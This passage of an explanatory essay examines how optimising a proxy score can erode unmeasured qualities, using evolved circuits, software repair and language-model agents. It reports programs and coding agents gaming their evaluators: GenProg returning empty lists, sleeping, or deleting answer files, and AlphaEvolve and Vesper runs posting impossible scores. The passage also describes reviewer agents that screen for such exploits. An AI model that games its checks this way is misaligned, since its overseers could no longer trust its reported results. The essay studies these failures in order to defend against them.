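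Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one. The firm meets this condition if it starts at (3, 3), because the best it can do with y = 0 is 4.25, which is less than its starting value of 6. It does not meet the condition if it starts at (2, 2). When the condition holds, fully optimising the proxy must leave the firm worse off than when it started.

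This version is more useful to the firm because it raises a question people can discuss without a formula. Would the fastest possible robot, with the worst possible behaviour on wet floors, be worse than the robot the firm has now? If so, and if speed and wet-floor behaviour compete for the same budget, the firm should not run the search to the end on dry trials alone.

Both conditions concern where the process ends, so neither shows how soon the true value will start to fall. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a summary of the referees' opinions, was favourable overall but recorded doubts about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

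Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. If the optimiser can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when the true utility does. Alternatively, the person can keep changing the proxy according to each attribute's *sensitivity*:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from giving it a little more of the budget. At x = 4 and y = 2, an extra millisecond adds four times as much utility when it goes to the wet-floor routine as when it goes to dry-floor driving, so the firm should switch to scoring wet-floor performance. The process reaches the best possible state when the two remedies are combined, so that each step scores only the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the rest constant.

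Neth replies that people use proxies because they can't measure everything, but this remedy requires them to measure every attribute and what it contributes. A less demanding policy is to stop when things start to get worse. The firm in the table would then stop soon after using up its spare computing time. It wouldn't need to know the exact value of wet-floor driving, but it would need at least an occasional wet trial to notice the decline.

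### A circuit that depended on one chip

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit that showed how much a search can use without its designer knowing. He worked with a field-programmable gate array, a chip with reconfigurable cells and connections. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* reports that every fitness evaluation measured a circuit's performance on the real chip.

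The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. According to McDaniel's (2007) slides on Thompson's paper, each test consisted of ten half-second tones, five at each frequency. The circuit had a 10 by 10 array of cells and no clock, the regular signal that synchronizes ordinary digital circuits.

Evolution produced a very compact circuit that performed the task. Some of its cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They must have influenced the rest through a physical effect that a normal circuit diagram leaves out, such as interaction through the power supply or interference between neighbouring cells. The circuit also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip or took it outside the temperature range in which it had evolved.

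The scoring rule was reasonable for telling tones apart. In s(x) = Σ p(c) · r(x, c), the omission was in p(c), which gave all its weight to one patch of one chip in one laboratory, so the score did not measure a circuit's ability to work anywhere else. The random circuits that started the search did not have this ability, so they could not lose it as the warehouse controller had. Selection assembled a detector from whatever helped on that chip, including properties that another chip might not share.

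Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, responded by evaluating each candidate on several chips kept in different conditions, including different temperatures. They evolved a tone detector that worked across them. A circuit that relied on a peculiarity of one chip would score badly on the others, so selection favoured designs that didn't need it.

This success also shows that a circuit could be both portable and accurate, so the two properties did not have to compete in the way the theorem requires. The earlier search did not select for portability, and it reached a circuit that wasn't portable first.

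Testing candidates on several chips removes the advantage of relying on anything that varies among the chips, but candidates can still exploit properties that all the chips share. If every chip is the same model on the same kind of circuit board, a candidate can rely on features of that model or board without lowering its score. The same is true of anything that stays constant in the laboratory, such as nearby equipment.

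Layzell met a case of this kind in later work with Jon Bird. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal of its own, but some of the successful candidates were picking up radio signals from nearby computers. These circuits scored well because their output oscillated, but they would have stopped working in a room without the computers, which nobody had thought of as part of the test conditions.

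### Satisfying the check without doing the task

A search can also exploit the rule that judges the result. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and many colleagues, collects researchers' first-hand accounts of such cases. One concerns GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. Its users gave it a sorting program with a bug and a test that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, and the program passed because an empty list contains no numbers out of order.

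A sorting program's output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. The test scored only the order, and the repaired program did not preserve the input's items at all.

A correct sorting program would also have received full marks, and no budget forced the search to choose one that returns an empty list. But a small edit is enough to make a program return nothing, whereas a working repair requires the right change in the right place. When several kinds of program get the same top score, a search tends to return the kind that is easiest to reach. The theorem therefore covers only some of the cases in which selection exploits an omission.

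GenProg exploited other evaluations in similar ways. When the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept indefinitely, because sleeping uses almost none. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and programs that did nothing then received full marks. Checking that the output contains every input item would have prevented the empty list but neither of these failures. The collection consists of memorable anecdotes, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

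Language models have made evaluators' loopholes easier to find, because a model that can interpret code can also infer how it will be scored. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. Unintended solutions were a frequent cause of failure. One participant said that runs that seemed to be going well were often cheating, and another described a program that defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant.

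The mathematicians usually dealt with this by starting a short run, looking at what it produced, closing the loophole and starting again. The interface also included a critique agent, a language model that compared each experiment's set-up with a list of known loopholes before the main search began. It caught many common problems, but new ones still appeared during the runs. The study is based on interviews and usage records from Google DeepMind's own system and, by its own account, there is little evidence on how well the system's supporting tools work.

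Even a strictly correct measure with no loopholes may give the search too little guidance. One participant wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible, and AlphaEvolve made no progress because nearly every attempt got the same score. Partial credit for cutting most of the edges would have provided some guidance, but the participant pointed out that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. The team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions without favoring them.

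Partial credit of this kind can mislead a search even when the measure also rewards the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay in a state useful for reaching its goal or go on to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate state, the agent earns a higher average reward by staying there permanently. The proxy fails because it treats a means as valuable in itself, even though it leaves nothing out.

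### A second agent as reviewer

A search can also inspect each candidate before using it as a parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a system called Vesper that does this. After a program receives its score, a separate language-model agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper excludes flagged programs from the pool of parents, because a single program with an inflated score could otherwise dominate selection and spread its exploit through the population.

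One test of Vesper used a standard geometry problem, placing 26 circles in a unit square without overlaps to maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result is 2.634. With the stronger of two models and no reviewer, the highest recorded score was over ten billion, which is impossible. With a reviewer, the system flagged about 8% of the programs in one configuration and 17% in another, where the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the programs from a cheaper, weaker model.

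Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, and that review becomes more necessary as models improve. This conclusion is tentative because they tested only two models on one task, with two runs per configuration.

The reviewer did not lead to better valid programs. When the researchers discarded all scores above 3, the stronger model's best result was 2.63599 both with and without a reviewer, and 2.63110 with a reviewer when the agents could consult the database. For the weaker model without the database, review lowered the best result from 2.63586 to 2.62721, probably because it used part of a fixed budget without finding anything to remove. The false scores evidently did not ruin the unreviewed searches, though they might ruin a search that focuses more on its top scorers.

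A simple cut-off was enough here because the false scores were absurd. It would not catch a program that gained a few thousandths by exploiting a rounding error, and a false result of that size could easily pass for a discovery. A reviewer that reads the code is more likely to notice the exploit.

But a reviewer that decides which candidates may reproduce is part of the fitness measure. If the reviewer overlooks some kind of exploit, programs that use that exploit will survive, and over many rounds the search will select for exploits the reviewer misses. For example, if the firm added a reviewer that rejects any warehouse controller without a wet-floor routine, the search might keep code that looks like such a routine, whether or not it still works.

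### Selecting the luckiest

Even a measure that omits nothing can mislead if it is noisy. A warehouse controller may score well for an hour because the aisles happened to be clear. Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026) show in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* that very strict selection can slow progress when scores are noisy.

In their model, each of N individuals has a genotype, a single number that represents its inherited quality. A child inherits its parent's number plus a random mutation. Its phenotype, which is what selection acts on, is the child's genotype plus random noise that averages zero and is not inherited. The K individuals with the highest phenotypes become the parents of the next generation. The strictness of selection is given by γ, where

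K = N^γ

A small γ means that few individuals reproduce. The other important quantity, μ, is the spread of the mutations divided by the spread of the noise, so μ = 1/3 means that the noise is spread three times as widely as the mutations.

Starting from a large γ, stricter selection speeds up adaptation, as one would expect. Below a critical value, it slows adaptation down. For one common shape of noise and a very large population, Talyigás and colleagues derive a formula for that value. These are the results for some round numbers, with K calculated for a population of 100,000:

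| Spread of noise relative to mutations | Critical γ | Best number of parents |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 0 | A small fixed number |
| 2 times as wide | 1/3 | About 46 |
| 3 times as wide | 1/2 | About 316 |
| 4 times as wide | 3/5 | 1,000 |

The numbers of parents are approximate because real populations approach the formula very slowly as they grow. Simulations of 100,000 individuals showed the same overall pattern.

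Selection that keeps very few parents usually misses the best genotypes. Mutation produces only a few individuals of exceptional inherited quality in each generation, and most of them have ordinary luck. With so few places, the phenotype needed to qualify is higher than even the best genotype would produce with average luck, so only very lucky individuals get in. Keeping more parents lowers the threshold enough for the best genotype to qualify with average luck.

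This harm builds up over many generations as the search repeatedly loses its best material, so it does not show up in the immediate response to selection. Overly strict selection also makes the population very uniform. Two randomly chosen individuals typically have a common ancestor only about 1/μ generations back, or about three generations when the noise is three times as wide as the mutations.

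Talyigás and colleagues present this as a case of Goodhart's law in evolution, since selecting too strongly on the phenotype slows improvement in the genotype. It differs from omission because the phenotype is correct on average, and its errors don't favour any particular kind of individual. The genotype still improves in the model, though more slowly than it could, whereas in the budget example the thing the firm cares about gets worse.

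The two problems also need different remedies. If the firm's scores are noisy, it can run each controller for ten hours instead of one, or keep more controllers as parents. Once the noise is narrower than the spread of the mutations, the critical value disappears and very strict selection is no longer a problem. Without wet trials, longer trials on dry floors would not protect the wet-floor routine. They could even speed up its loss, because they would help the search detect the tiny gains from cutting it further.

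## Unscored behaviour in programs and agents evolved by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole program in one reply, so unscored code may disappear in a single round, without the slow accumulation of mutations seen in Lenski's bacteria. Unscored code may also last for many rounds without selection preserving it, because some models copy almost everything they have no reason to change.

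Much of the evidence comes from 2026 experiments on agents. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading the results. Its *harness* is the material around the model that shapes those steps, such as instructions, tool code and stored notes. In most of these experiments, the model stays fixed and only the harness evolves.

### Three factors in a loss

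Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives Self-Evolution*, write the chance that one proposal costs a program a particular component as

h = r · d · A

Here r is the probability that the proposal rewrites the part of the program that holds the component, d is the probability that the rewrite drops the component, and A is the probability that the search accepts the result.

Suppose the firm's controller has five files and each proposal rewrites one at random, so r = 0.2 for the file containing the wet-floor routine. If one in ten rewrites of that file drops the routine (d = 0.1), and the search accepts a quarter of the candidates without it (A = 0.25), then h = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.005, or one loss per 200 proposals on average. The damage rate u in the earlier formulas corresponds to r·d, which is 0.02 here. Selection affects h only through A, so if the routine has no effect on dry floors,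 only a low r or d can protect it.

Li and colleagues measured these factors in an agent that looks for objects in a simulated household. One of its code files contained a table of the most likely places to find 61 types of object. The agent succeeded in 88.2% of games with the table and 83.6% when it searched in a default order. Some places are about equally likely to hold a given object, and their order in the table goes unscored because it makes no measurable difference to success.

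The researchers asked five language models to rewrite the harness, without letting a score decide which rewrites to keep. The middle column gives the average share of near-tied pairs that kept their order after one rewrite:

| Proposer | Order kept per rewrite | Typical treatment of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.999 | Copied it almost word for word |
| gemma-3-27b | 0.983 | Edited about 6 of the 61 rows |
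| Qwen3.6 | 0.93 | Kept it whole or deleted it |
| gpt-6-luna | 0.59 | Removed rows, mostly keeping the order in the rest |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.002 | Left out most of the rows |

Gemma's prompt covered the whole harness, while the other models' prompts covered only the tool file, so Gemma's figure isn't strictly comparable with theirs. The differences between models are still very large.

In the worst result, gpt-oss-120b copied only a few rows in 153 of 157 new files and replaced the others with a comment indicating that they were unchanged. GEPA, the evolutionary system in this test, stores the model's reply as the new file, so the omitted rows were lost. The same model kept 96% of the order in ShinkaEvolve, where it supplied only the lines it was changing. The rate d therefore depends on the edit format as well as the model. With Qwen3.6, ShinkaEvolve's small patches changed or lost the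 table 0.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% for full rewrites.

Qwen3.6 also lost the table more often when it contained numerical codes instead of names, although both versions produced the same searches. The model's stated reasons for deleting the table were usually that it was hard-coded or static. A comment explaining where the coded table came from reduced the share of rewrites that changed or lost the table from 52.5% to 23.3%, and an instruction to keep the table reduced the share to 11.4%. An unrelated comment of equal length had no detectable effect. The explanation also had no detectable effect with gpt-6-luna, so a comment about the purpose of the wet-floor routine might protect it from one proposer but not from another.

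Over a whole run, the routine is exposed only to the accepted rewrites between the starting program and the winner, and there may be very few of these. Pelleriti and colleagues' EvoTrace dataset contains 121 runs of four evolutionary frameworks, most with 100 iterations. The median winner was only 4 steps from the starting program on programming contests and 6 on mathematical tasks.

At the rates in the table, about 99.6% of unscored detail would survive four rewrites with Llama, 75% with Qwen3.6 and 12% with gpt-6-luna. This assumes that every rewrite changes the file containing the detail and does the same proportion of damage. The first assumption is often too pessimistic. When GEPA could change either the prompt or the tool file, 19 of 28 final agents in Li and colleagues' experiment had no accepted edit to the tool file in their ancestry. Later rewrites may also do proportionally less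 damage, because a model that has already removed the rows it treats as useless has fewer left to remove.

### How many trials each decision needs

Selection can protect a useful component only if its value shows in the trial results. By default, GEPA compares a new candidate with its parent on three games and accepts the candidate only if it wins more of them than the parent does. A candidate that has lost something useful can easily pass this test by luck.

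Li and colleagues modelled each game as an independent success or failure, with the parent succeeding 88.2% of the time. The same model gives these chances of acceptance for two kinds of rewrite:

| Rewrite | 3 games | 10 games |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on success | 23% | 36% |
| Drops the table | 20% | 26% |
| Second row divided by first | 0.87 | 0.73 |

In this model, the search is more likely to accept both rewrites, including the one that drops the table, with ten games than with three, because ties count as rejections and a ten-game comparison produces fewer ties. Ten games also help the search distinguish between the two, so rewrites that drop the table make up a smaller share of those accepted.

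With three games per decision, selection gave almost no protection. The accepted edits contained 29 losses, compared with the 30.2 expected from the proposers' habits alone. Rewrites that broke the tool file cut the success rate by 12.7 percentage points, but they passed in 4 of 9 cases, about the same rate as rewrites that kept the file working (36 of 87).

At ten games, accepted edits contained 14% of the predicted losses, but the search accepted 1.87 times as many edits to the tool file, which offset part of the improvement. The estimated loss rate per proposal was about a third of the rate at three games. Its uncertainty range ran from zero to slightly more than the three-game rate, so the experiment doesn't establish that ten games reduced losses per proposal.

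The filtering among accepted edits was stronger than the table's modest value would explain, because many deletions came with other damage. At ten games, 18 of 31 deletions came in rewrites that broke the whole file. A second table in the same file had no measurable value, yet the search accepted only 2 of 19 rewrites that lost it, compared with 27 of 65 that kept it. Damage to an unscored component is removed when it occurs alongside damage that lowers the score. Geneticists call this background selection, the reverse of hitchhiking.

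A larger comparison at the end of a run can reveal damage that the smaller ones miss. In runs with 30 games per decision, some accepted edits damaged the table, but the system chose its final agent by scores on 40 validation games. Candidates without the table scored lower, and none of the 26 accepted edits in the winners' ancestry had removed it. This protection depends on the table's effect on success. If all 40 games were the equivalent of dry floors, the final comparison would not protect the wet-floor routine unless its loss came with other damage that lowered the score.

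The formula also multiplies d by A as if they were independent, but Qwen3.6 lost the table more often when the parent had left room for improvement (13.0% of the time, against 5.7%), and those are the only cases where a candidate can win. Most of the detailed measurements come from one agent model in the household simulation, so the rates may not carry over to other programs, even if the three factors do.

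### Deleted lines that come back

Bacteria that have completely lost a gene can recover it only from an outside source, but a language model can write a deleted function again. It may have learned similar code in training, or it may find such code in the past programs that the search puts in its prompt.

Pelleriti and colleagues found that in the median EvoTrace run, about 30% of the lines that edits added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. The median gap between deletion and return was five iterations, and the share of returning lines rose over the course of 118 of the 121 runs. This happened with all four frameworks and all five language models.

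When a deleted line returns, the lost behaviour does not necessarily return with it. A search that changes a constant from 0.15 to 0.12 and back deletes a line and then restores it, and adjusting numerical settings was the most common kind of edit. Even if a whole function returns, the program may no longer call it. The figure suggests that the wet-floor routine could return after being deleted, but no trial on a dry floor would favour a candidate that had regained it.

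The researchers also took 36 prompts that had produced a new best program and repeated each one ten times. The new programs almost never matched the original, but their median score was 76% of the original's. A successful idea can therefore be fairly easy to reproduce, although the code differs each time. Each version may treat untested inputs differently, so a program that recovers most of the score may not share the original's unscored behaviour.

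The private tests for the contest problems revealed some of those differences. The public gains that reversed on these tests, described earlier, came from only 30 run-problem pairs. Each framework had seven or eight problems on average, so an overfitting rate of 30% means two or three problems. It therefore remains uncertain how often such reversals occur.

Another EvoTrace result suggests a way to expose unscored code to fewer rewrites. On the mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues automatically tuned the constants in programs from the middle of a run, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score from the whole run. A firm could similarly stop rewriting its controller early and adjust only the constants that affect dry-floor driving. The researchers did not test whether this preserves unscored behaviour. Contest programs or robots might also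 benefit more from later rewrites.

### A score that rises while other abilities decline

Losses are easier to identify in a game, because a program can judge each move. *Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of three published self-improving systems on Gomoku, a board game where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. All three systems used the same language model and practised against the same three computer opponents.

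One system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, repeatedly rewrote the source code of its playing strategy. Ban and colleagues later gave each version 1,756 fixed positions and checked whether it chose a move that met the main tactical need, such as winning at once or blocking the opponent. They also played 20 games between each version and the strongest opponent:

| Version | Score during evolution | Wins out of 20 | Positions passed |
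|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not listed | 20 | 48.7% |
| 1 | 150.4 | 0 | 78.6% |
| 2 | 275.2 | 15 | 70.7% |
| 3 | 347.0 | 19 | 70.5% |
| 5 | 357.8 | 9 | 64.6% |
| 6 | 312.6 | 0 | 63.0% |
| 7 | 312.6 | 0 | 63.0% |

Between versions 1 and 7 the score more than doubled, from 150.4 to 312.6. But version 5 failed 103 positions that version 3 had passed, and passed no new ones (version 4 belonged to a side branch). Version 6 failed another 29 and again passed no new ones. The score rose slightly from version 3 to version 5, then fell from version 5 to version 6.

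The rise at version 5 came from the way the score combined different results. Each version played the strongest opponent five times, and winning all five games was worth 150 points, so each win was worth 30. The average length of those games also added one point per move. A version could therefore make up for one fewer win by making the games 30 moves longer on average. Version 5 left 11 of the 20 later games undecided. A long game may be a sign of good defence against a strong opponent, but because length earned points separately, it could partly make up for not winning.

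Results on the fixed positions are not a reliable substitute for the score. The starting program passed the fewest positions but won every game, while version 1 passed the most and lost every game. From version 1 to version 3, the share of positions passed fell while wins rose from 0 to 19. The evidence of a real decline is stronger for versions 5 and 6, which passed fewer positions and also won fewer games.

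In a second system, Reflexion, the agent writes lessons after each game and reads them before choosing later moves. It does not select among competing variants, but its results show how a rising success rate can conceal a decline. The probability of a successful move is

P(pass) = P(legal) × P(pass | legal)

Without any lessons, 49.8% of the agent's moves were legal and 16.0% of those passed, for an overall pass rate of 8.0%. With one set of lessons, 83.5% were legal and 12.3% of those passed, which raised the overall pass rate to 10.3%. The lessons had taught the agent to avoid occupied points but not to choose better among the free ones.

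Newly legal moves might have come from harder positions, which would lower the second factor even if the agent's judgement hadn't changed. Ban and colleagues therefore looked only at positions where the agent made legal moves both with and without its lessons. With the two sets of lessons they examined this way, the agent passed 12 and 19 fewer of these positions than it did without them. The overall rate still improved steadily, so a firm that tracked only that rate would have missed the decline.

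### Good parts that fail in combination

The third system, Voyager, stores what it learns as small programs called skills. The agent also writes a script that selects which skill to use. During evolution the system gained an attacking skill and began to build open fours, which are rows of four stones with both ends free. An open four usually wins because the opponent can block only one end.

In all 20 games against the strongest opponent, the evolved system built an open four and could then have won with its next move. It missed the win each time and lost every game.

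The script first checked whether the opponent could win on the next move. If so, it blocked that move without looking for a winning move of its own. This order is harmless when only one player is one move from winning. In these games both players were, and the opponent had two winning points, so blocking one left the other open.

Ban and colleagues then removed the attacking skill and left the script and the other skills unchanged. The system still built open fours, and it won all 20 games. An early version with only the first skills had built no open fours, so the faulty order of checks had fewer chances to do harm. Neither the attacking skill nor the blocking rule looked wrong on its own.

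In a game, a candidate's own moves help determine which positions arise. In the formula s(x) = Σ p(c) · r(x, c), where p(c) is the share of trials in context c, p therefore depends on x as well. A new skill can make a rare context common, and the result may then depend on code that earlier versions hardly used. For example, if the warehouse controller learned to overtake slower robots, it would meet oncoming traffic that the old controller had never faced. A check that was adequate for the old controller could then fail, even if the check itself had not changed.

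The 20 Voyager games are weaker evidence than 20 different games would be, because they followed only four different sequences of moves. Ban and colleagues also studied only one game with one language model, and did not test whether repeated evolution would produce the same faults. The three systems show that a measure can rise without reflecting these failures, but they do not show how common the failures are.

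### Earlier tasks and the retention constraint

A change of tasks during evolution can turn scored behaviour into unscored behaviour. Suppose the firm first evolves its controller on small warehouses and then switches every trial to large ones. Skills that matter only in small warehouses stop earning points. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, call the resulting decline *capability erosion*. If L_old(R) is the average loss on the earlier tasks for an agent in state R, erosion occurs when an update from R to R′ gives

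L_old(R′) > L_old(R)

They derive the size of this effect for a small step. Suppose the agent is already at a minimum of the old loss. An update of size η follows the slope g of the new loss downhill, so it changes the agent by −ηg. The old loss then rises by approximately

(η²/2) · gᵀHg

where H describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. With a single parameter, a slope of 1 and a curvature of 4, a step of 0.1 adds 0.02 to the old loss, and a step of 0.05 adds only 0.005. In a direction where the old loss is flat, the step adds nothing. This agrees with the simulations in which small mutations preserved a response that large ones destroyed. But a rewrite of a whole program is not a small step, so the formula can't predict how much damage it will do.

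The proposed remedy is to minimise

L_new(R′) + λ · Ω(R′, R)

where Ω measures how far the update departs from whatever supported the earlier tasks, and λ sets how much that departure counts. When the agent learns by gradient training, Ω can be a penalty on changes to important parameters. When the system evolves a program, it needs some other description of what to keep.

Yu and colleagues built a workflow, a program of prompts and steps, on simple tasks in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They then evolved two copies of it on complex tasks for up to three rounds. They constrained the rewrites of one copy with reminders, drawn from the starting workflow, of its main objectives, output requirements and ways to avoid failure. When GPT-5.1 did the rewriting, the unconstrained copy finished at 41.8% on the simple tasks and the constrained copy at 52.8%.

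Both figures describe workflows after evolution, so the 11-point gap measures the benefit of the constraint, not a decline from the starting workflow. The percentages are averages over three sets of 14, 30 and 24 tasks, and they work out to 35 of 68 tasks solved with the constraint and 27 without it. Chance could account for a difference of that size in one round of evaluation, although the constrained workflow also led by 8.9 points with a smaller model.

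The constraint also raised the score on the complex tasks, from 23.9% to 33.4%, so the unconstrained search had not sacrificed performance on simple tasks to do better on complex ones. Yu and colleagues attribute its poor performance to an accumulation of checks. Each check addressed some past failure, but together they made the workflow reject valid actions and end recoverable conversations too early. The reminders may have helped mainly by keeping the workflow short.

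Their memory experiment did measure a decline. The agent kept written strategies for solving mathematics problems, and its average score on the old types of problem fell from 83.9% to 81.6% after it learned from a new type. When the system protected strategies that had repeatedly proved useful, the score fell to 83.3%. These averages cover two language models and three types of problem, but the 2.3-point drop is small and the researchers used a single random seed.

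In another experiment, the agent could store up to 30 skills and deleted the least used ones when it ran out of room. It could therefore lose a skill because the type of problem that required it was absent, even though keeping the skill did no harm. The constrained system merged similar skills to make room and protected those with a good record. After training on algebra, geometry and number theory in turn, it scored 84.4% on algebra with GPT-4o mini, compared with 82.6% without the constraint.

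A retention constraint can protect only the behaviour it describes. If the firm told the proposer to preserve slowing on slippery floors, that behaviour would have some protection even without a wet trial. But the proposer might keep the words or the structure of the routine while breaking its effect, and only a wet trial would reveal that the routine no longer worked.

### Replaying old tasks after every update

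Researchers can keep testing an agent on old tasks to find out when it stops solving them, instead of constraining its rewrites. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment that saves successive versions of an agent and reruns them on fixed sets of tasks. In one experiment, the agent changed its prompts, tools and supporting code over five passes through 80 training tasks, a mix of command-line work and difficult questions in mathematics and physics.

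The starting agent solved 34 of the 80 tasks, and the final agent solved 43, having gained 13 and lost 4. After the fourth pass, however, the agent solved only 6. A change to the code that assembled its messages had caused errors across many unrelated tasks, and the fifth pass fixed most of them at once by repairing that code. The researchers would have missed this failure if they had compared only the first and last versions.

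A fault in a shared component is easy to detect because it lowers nearly every score. The four lost tasks are harder to interpret, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next without any change to its harness. Ban and colleagues ran their Gomoku agent twice with no stored lessons. The second run passed 41 positions that the first had failed, and failed 37 of the 140 that the first had passed. Agents on longer tasks may be more or less consistent, but until someone replays the unchanged agent too, a loss of 4 tasks out of 34 is weak evidence of forgetting.

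The same kind of noise affected other SEAGym results. Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of tasks per update, and the starting agent's score on a separate set of 35 tasks ranged from 37.1% to 42.9%, a difference of two tasks. Some later changes were much larger. With 20 tasks per update the score rose from 40.0% to 57.1%, while with 80 it fell from 42.9% to 25.7%. The score also fell with 10 tasks per update, so using more tasks didn't consistently help or hurt. Each size was run only once, so it's unclear whether 20 would come out best again.

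The choice of training tasks also mattered. When Zheng and colleagues trained the agent only on exam questions, the version after the third pass improved on held-out tasks, but the final version scored zero on all of them. The agent trained on the mixed set also performed badly at one stage, but its final version did well. The researchers suggest that the command-line tasks exposed faults in the supporting code that the exam questions did not, which helped later updates repair them. They tested only these two kinds of tasks.

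Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested retention with a comparison group. Their agents learned one type of simulated trading task from two episodes and then had three episodes of unrelated tasks. If Y₂ and Y₅ are an agent's scores on the first type before and after the unrelated tasks, its retention loss is

L = max(0, Y₂ − Y₅)

This measure counts declines but ignores improvements, so an agent whose scores vary by chance will show an average loss even if it forgets nothing. To correct for this, Lin and colleagues subtracted the loss of an agent that went through the same episodes without storing anything.

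Eight of the nine methods Lin and colleagues tested lost less than this baseline on average. The exception was SkillOpt, which evolves written skills. Its loss exceeded the baseline's by 0.53 points on the benchmark's scale on average, and by 5.20 in the worst tenth of cases. They conclude that serious losses occur mostly in a minority of the paths that evolution takes. Further learning thus need not cause forgetting, at least over five updates in these trading tasks. But a firm that evolved one controller and found the wet-floor routine intact might lose it on a second run.

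The agents also proposed updates that would have brought substantial gains on held-out tasks, but the updates they selected fell short of those gains. Lin and colleagues identify evaluating candidates as the main bottleneck. A better proposer would not remove it, because the agents would still have to identify the better update using the available tests.

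## Whether a finite set of tests can be complete

Keeping separate scores and replaying old tasks can protect wet-floor driving only if some test separates good wet-floor controllers from bad ones. The firm can't run every possible test, because a robot might meet endless combinations of floor, load and traffic. But it may not need to, because for any fixed group of candidates, some finite set of tests gives the same dominance ranking as all possible tests would.

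*Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (de Jong and Pollack, 2003) proves this for coevolution, a kind of search in which the tests evolve alongside the candidates. The proof doesn't depend on where the tests come from, so it also applies to the firm's searches.

### One test for each pair

As before, candidate a dominates candidate b on a set of tests if a does at least as well as b on every test and better on at least one.

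Suppose there are n candidates and T is the set of all possible tests, which may be infinite. For each ordered pair of candidates (a, b), we keep any one test from T on which a does better than b, if there is one. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the resulting set E contains at most n(n − 1) tests. De Jong and Pollack call such a set a *complete evaluation set* and give n² as the limit on its size.

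To see that E gives the same ranking as T, suppose that a dominates b on E. If b did better than a on any test in T, E would include such a test for the pair (b, a), and a would not dominate b on E. So b never does better than a on T. Since a does better than b on at least one test in E, and that test is also in T, a dominates b on T.

Now suppose that a dominates b on T. Every test in E comes from T, so b does not do better than a on any test in E. Since a does better than b on some test in T, E includes such a test, chosen for the pair (a, b). Therefore a also dominates b on E.

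Ten candidates need at most 90 tests, and 100 candidates need at most 9,900. They usually need far fewer, because one test can separate many pairs. A test that half of 100 candidates pass separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. A search can also count the pairs it has separated so far. De Jong and Pollack (2004), in *Ideal evaluation from coevolution*, stress that the set is manageable in size and that progress towards it can be measured.

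### Three controllers and unlimited tests

Suppose that each test is one delivery, with a load of up to 100 kg, on a floor whose grip lies between 0 (none) and 1 (dry concrete). Load and grip can take any value in their ranges, so there are infinitely many tests. A controller passes if the floor has at least the grip it needs and the load is no heavier than it can manage:

| Controller | Grip needed | Heaviest load |
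|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 100 kg |
| B | 0.2 | 60 kg |
| C | 0.5 | 50 kg |

A beats both B and C when the robot has to carry 80 kg at a grip of 0.8. B beats both A and C when the load is 20 kg and the grip is 0.3. C doesn't beat either of them on any test, because A and B can each handle everything C can.

Two tests are therefore enough. On these two, A and B each dominate C, and neither dominates the other. The same is true over the infinite set.

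The firm could use these tests without knowing that the controllers differ in their grip and load limits. De Jong and Pollack call such hidden qualities *underlying objectives*. They assume that one candidate is better than another on some underlying objective exactly when it does better on some possible test. A complete evaluation set then ranks the candidates by all their underlying objectives, even if nobody has named or measured those objectives.

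This assumption rules out a faulty rule for judging outputs. If every test of a sorting program accepts an empty list as output, as GenProg's did, even a complete set of tests will rank programs by that faulty rule.

The number of underlying objectives can be much smaller than the number of tests. Jaśkowski and Krawiec, in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, give an example from Nim, a game in which players take sticks from piles. When one pile has one stick and the other has three, there are 144 strategies, but many always produce the same results. Merging these leaves six first-player strategies, which serve as candidates, and nine second-player strategies, which serve as tests.

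Four of the nine tests are enough to preserve every dominance relation among the candidates. Three of them form a scale of increasing difficulty, so a candidate that passes a harder test also passes the easier ones. The fourth forms a separate scale. Jaśkowski and Krawiec claim only that some problems have this kind of structure. A search can only estimate the number of scales from the candidates and tests it has used so far.

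### When the next candidate arrives

Suppose the search now produces controller D, which needs a grip of only 0.1 but can't carry more than 10 kg. Like C, D fails both of the firm's tests, so A and B appear to dominate it. But D is the only controller that can carry 5 kg at a grip of 0.15. A search that relied on the old tests could throw away its best controller for slippery floors.

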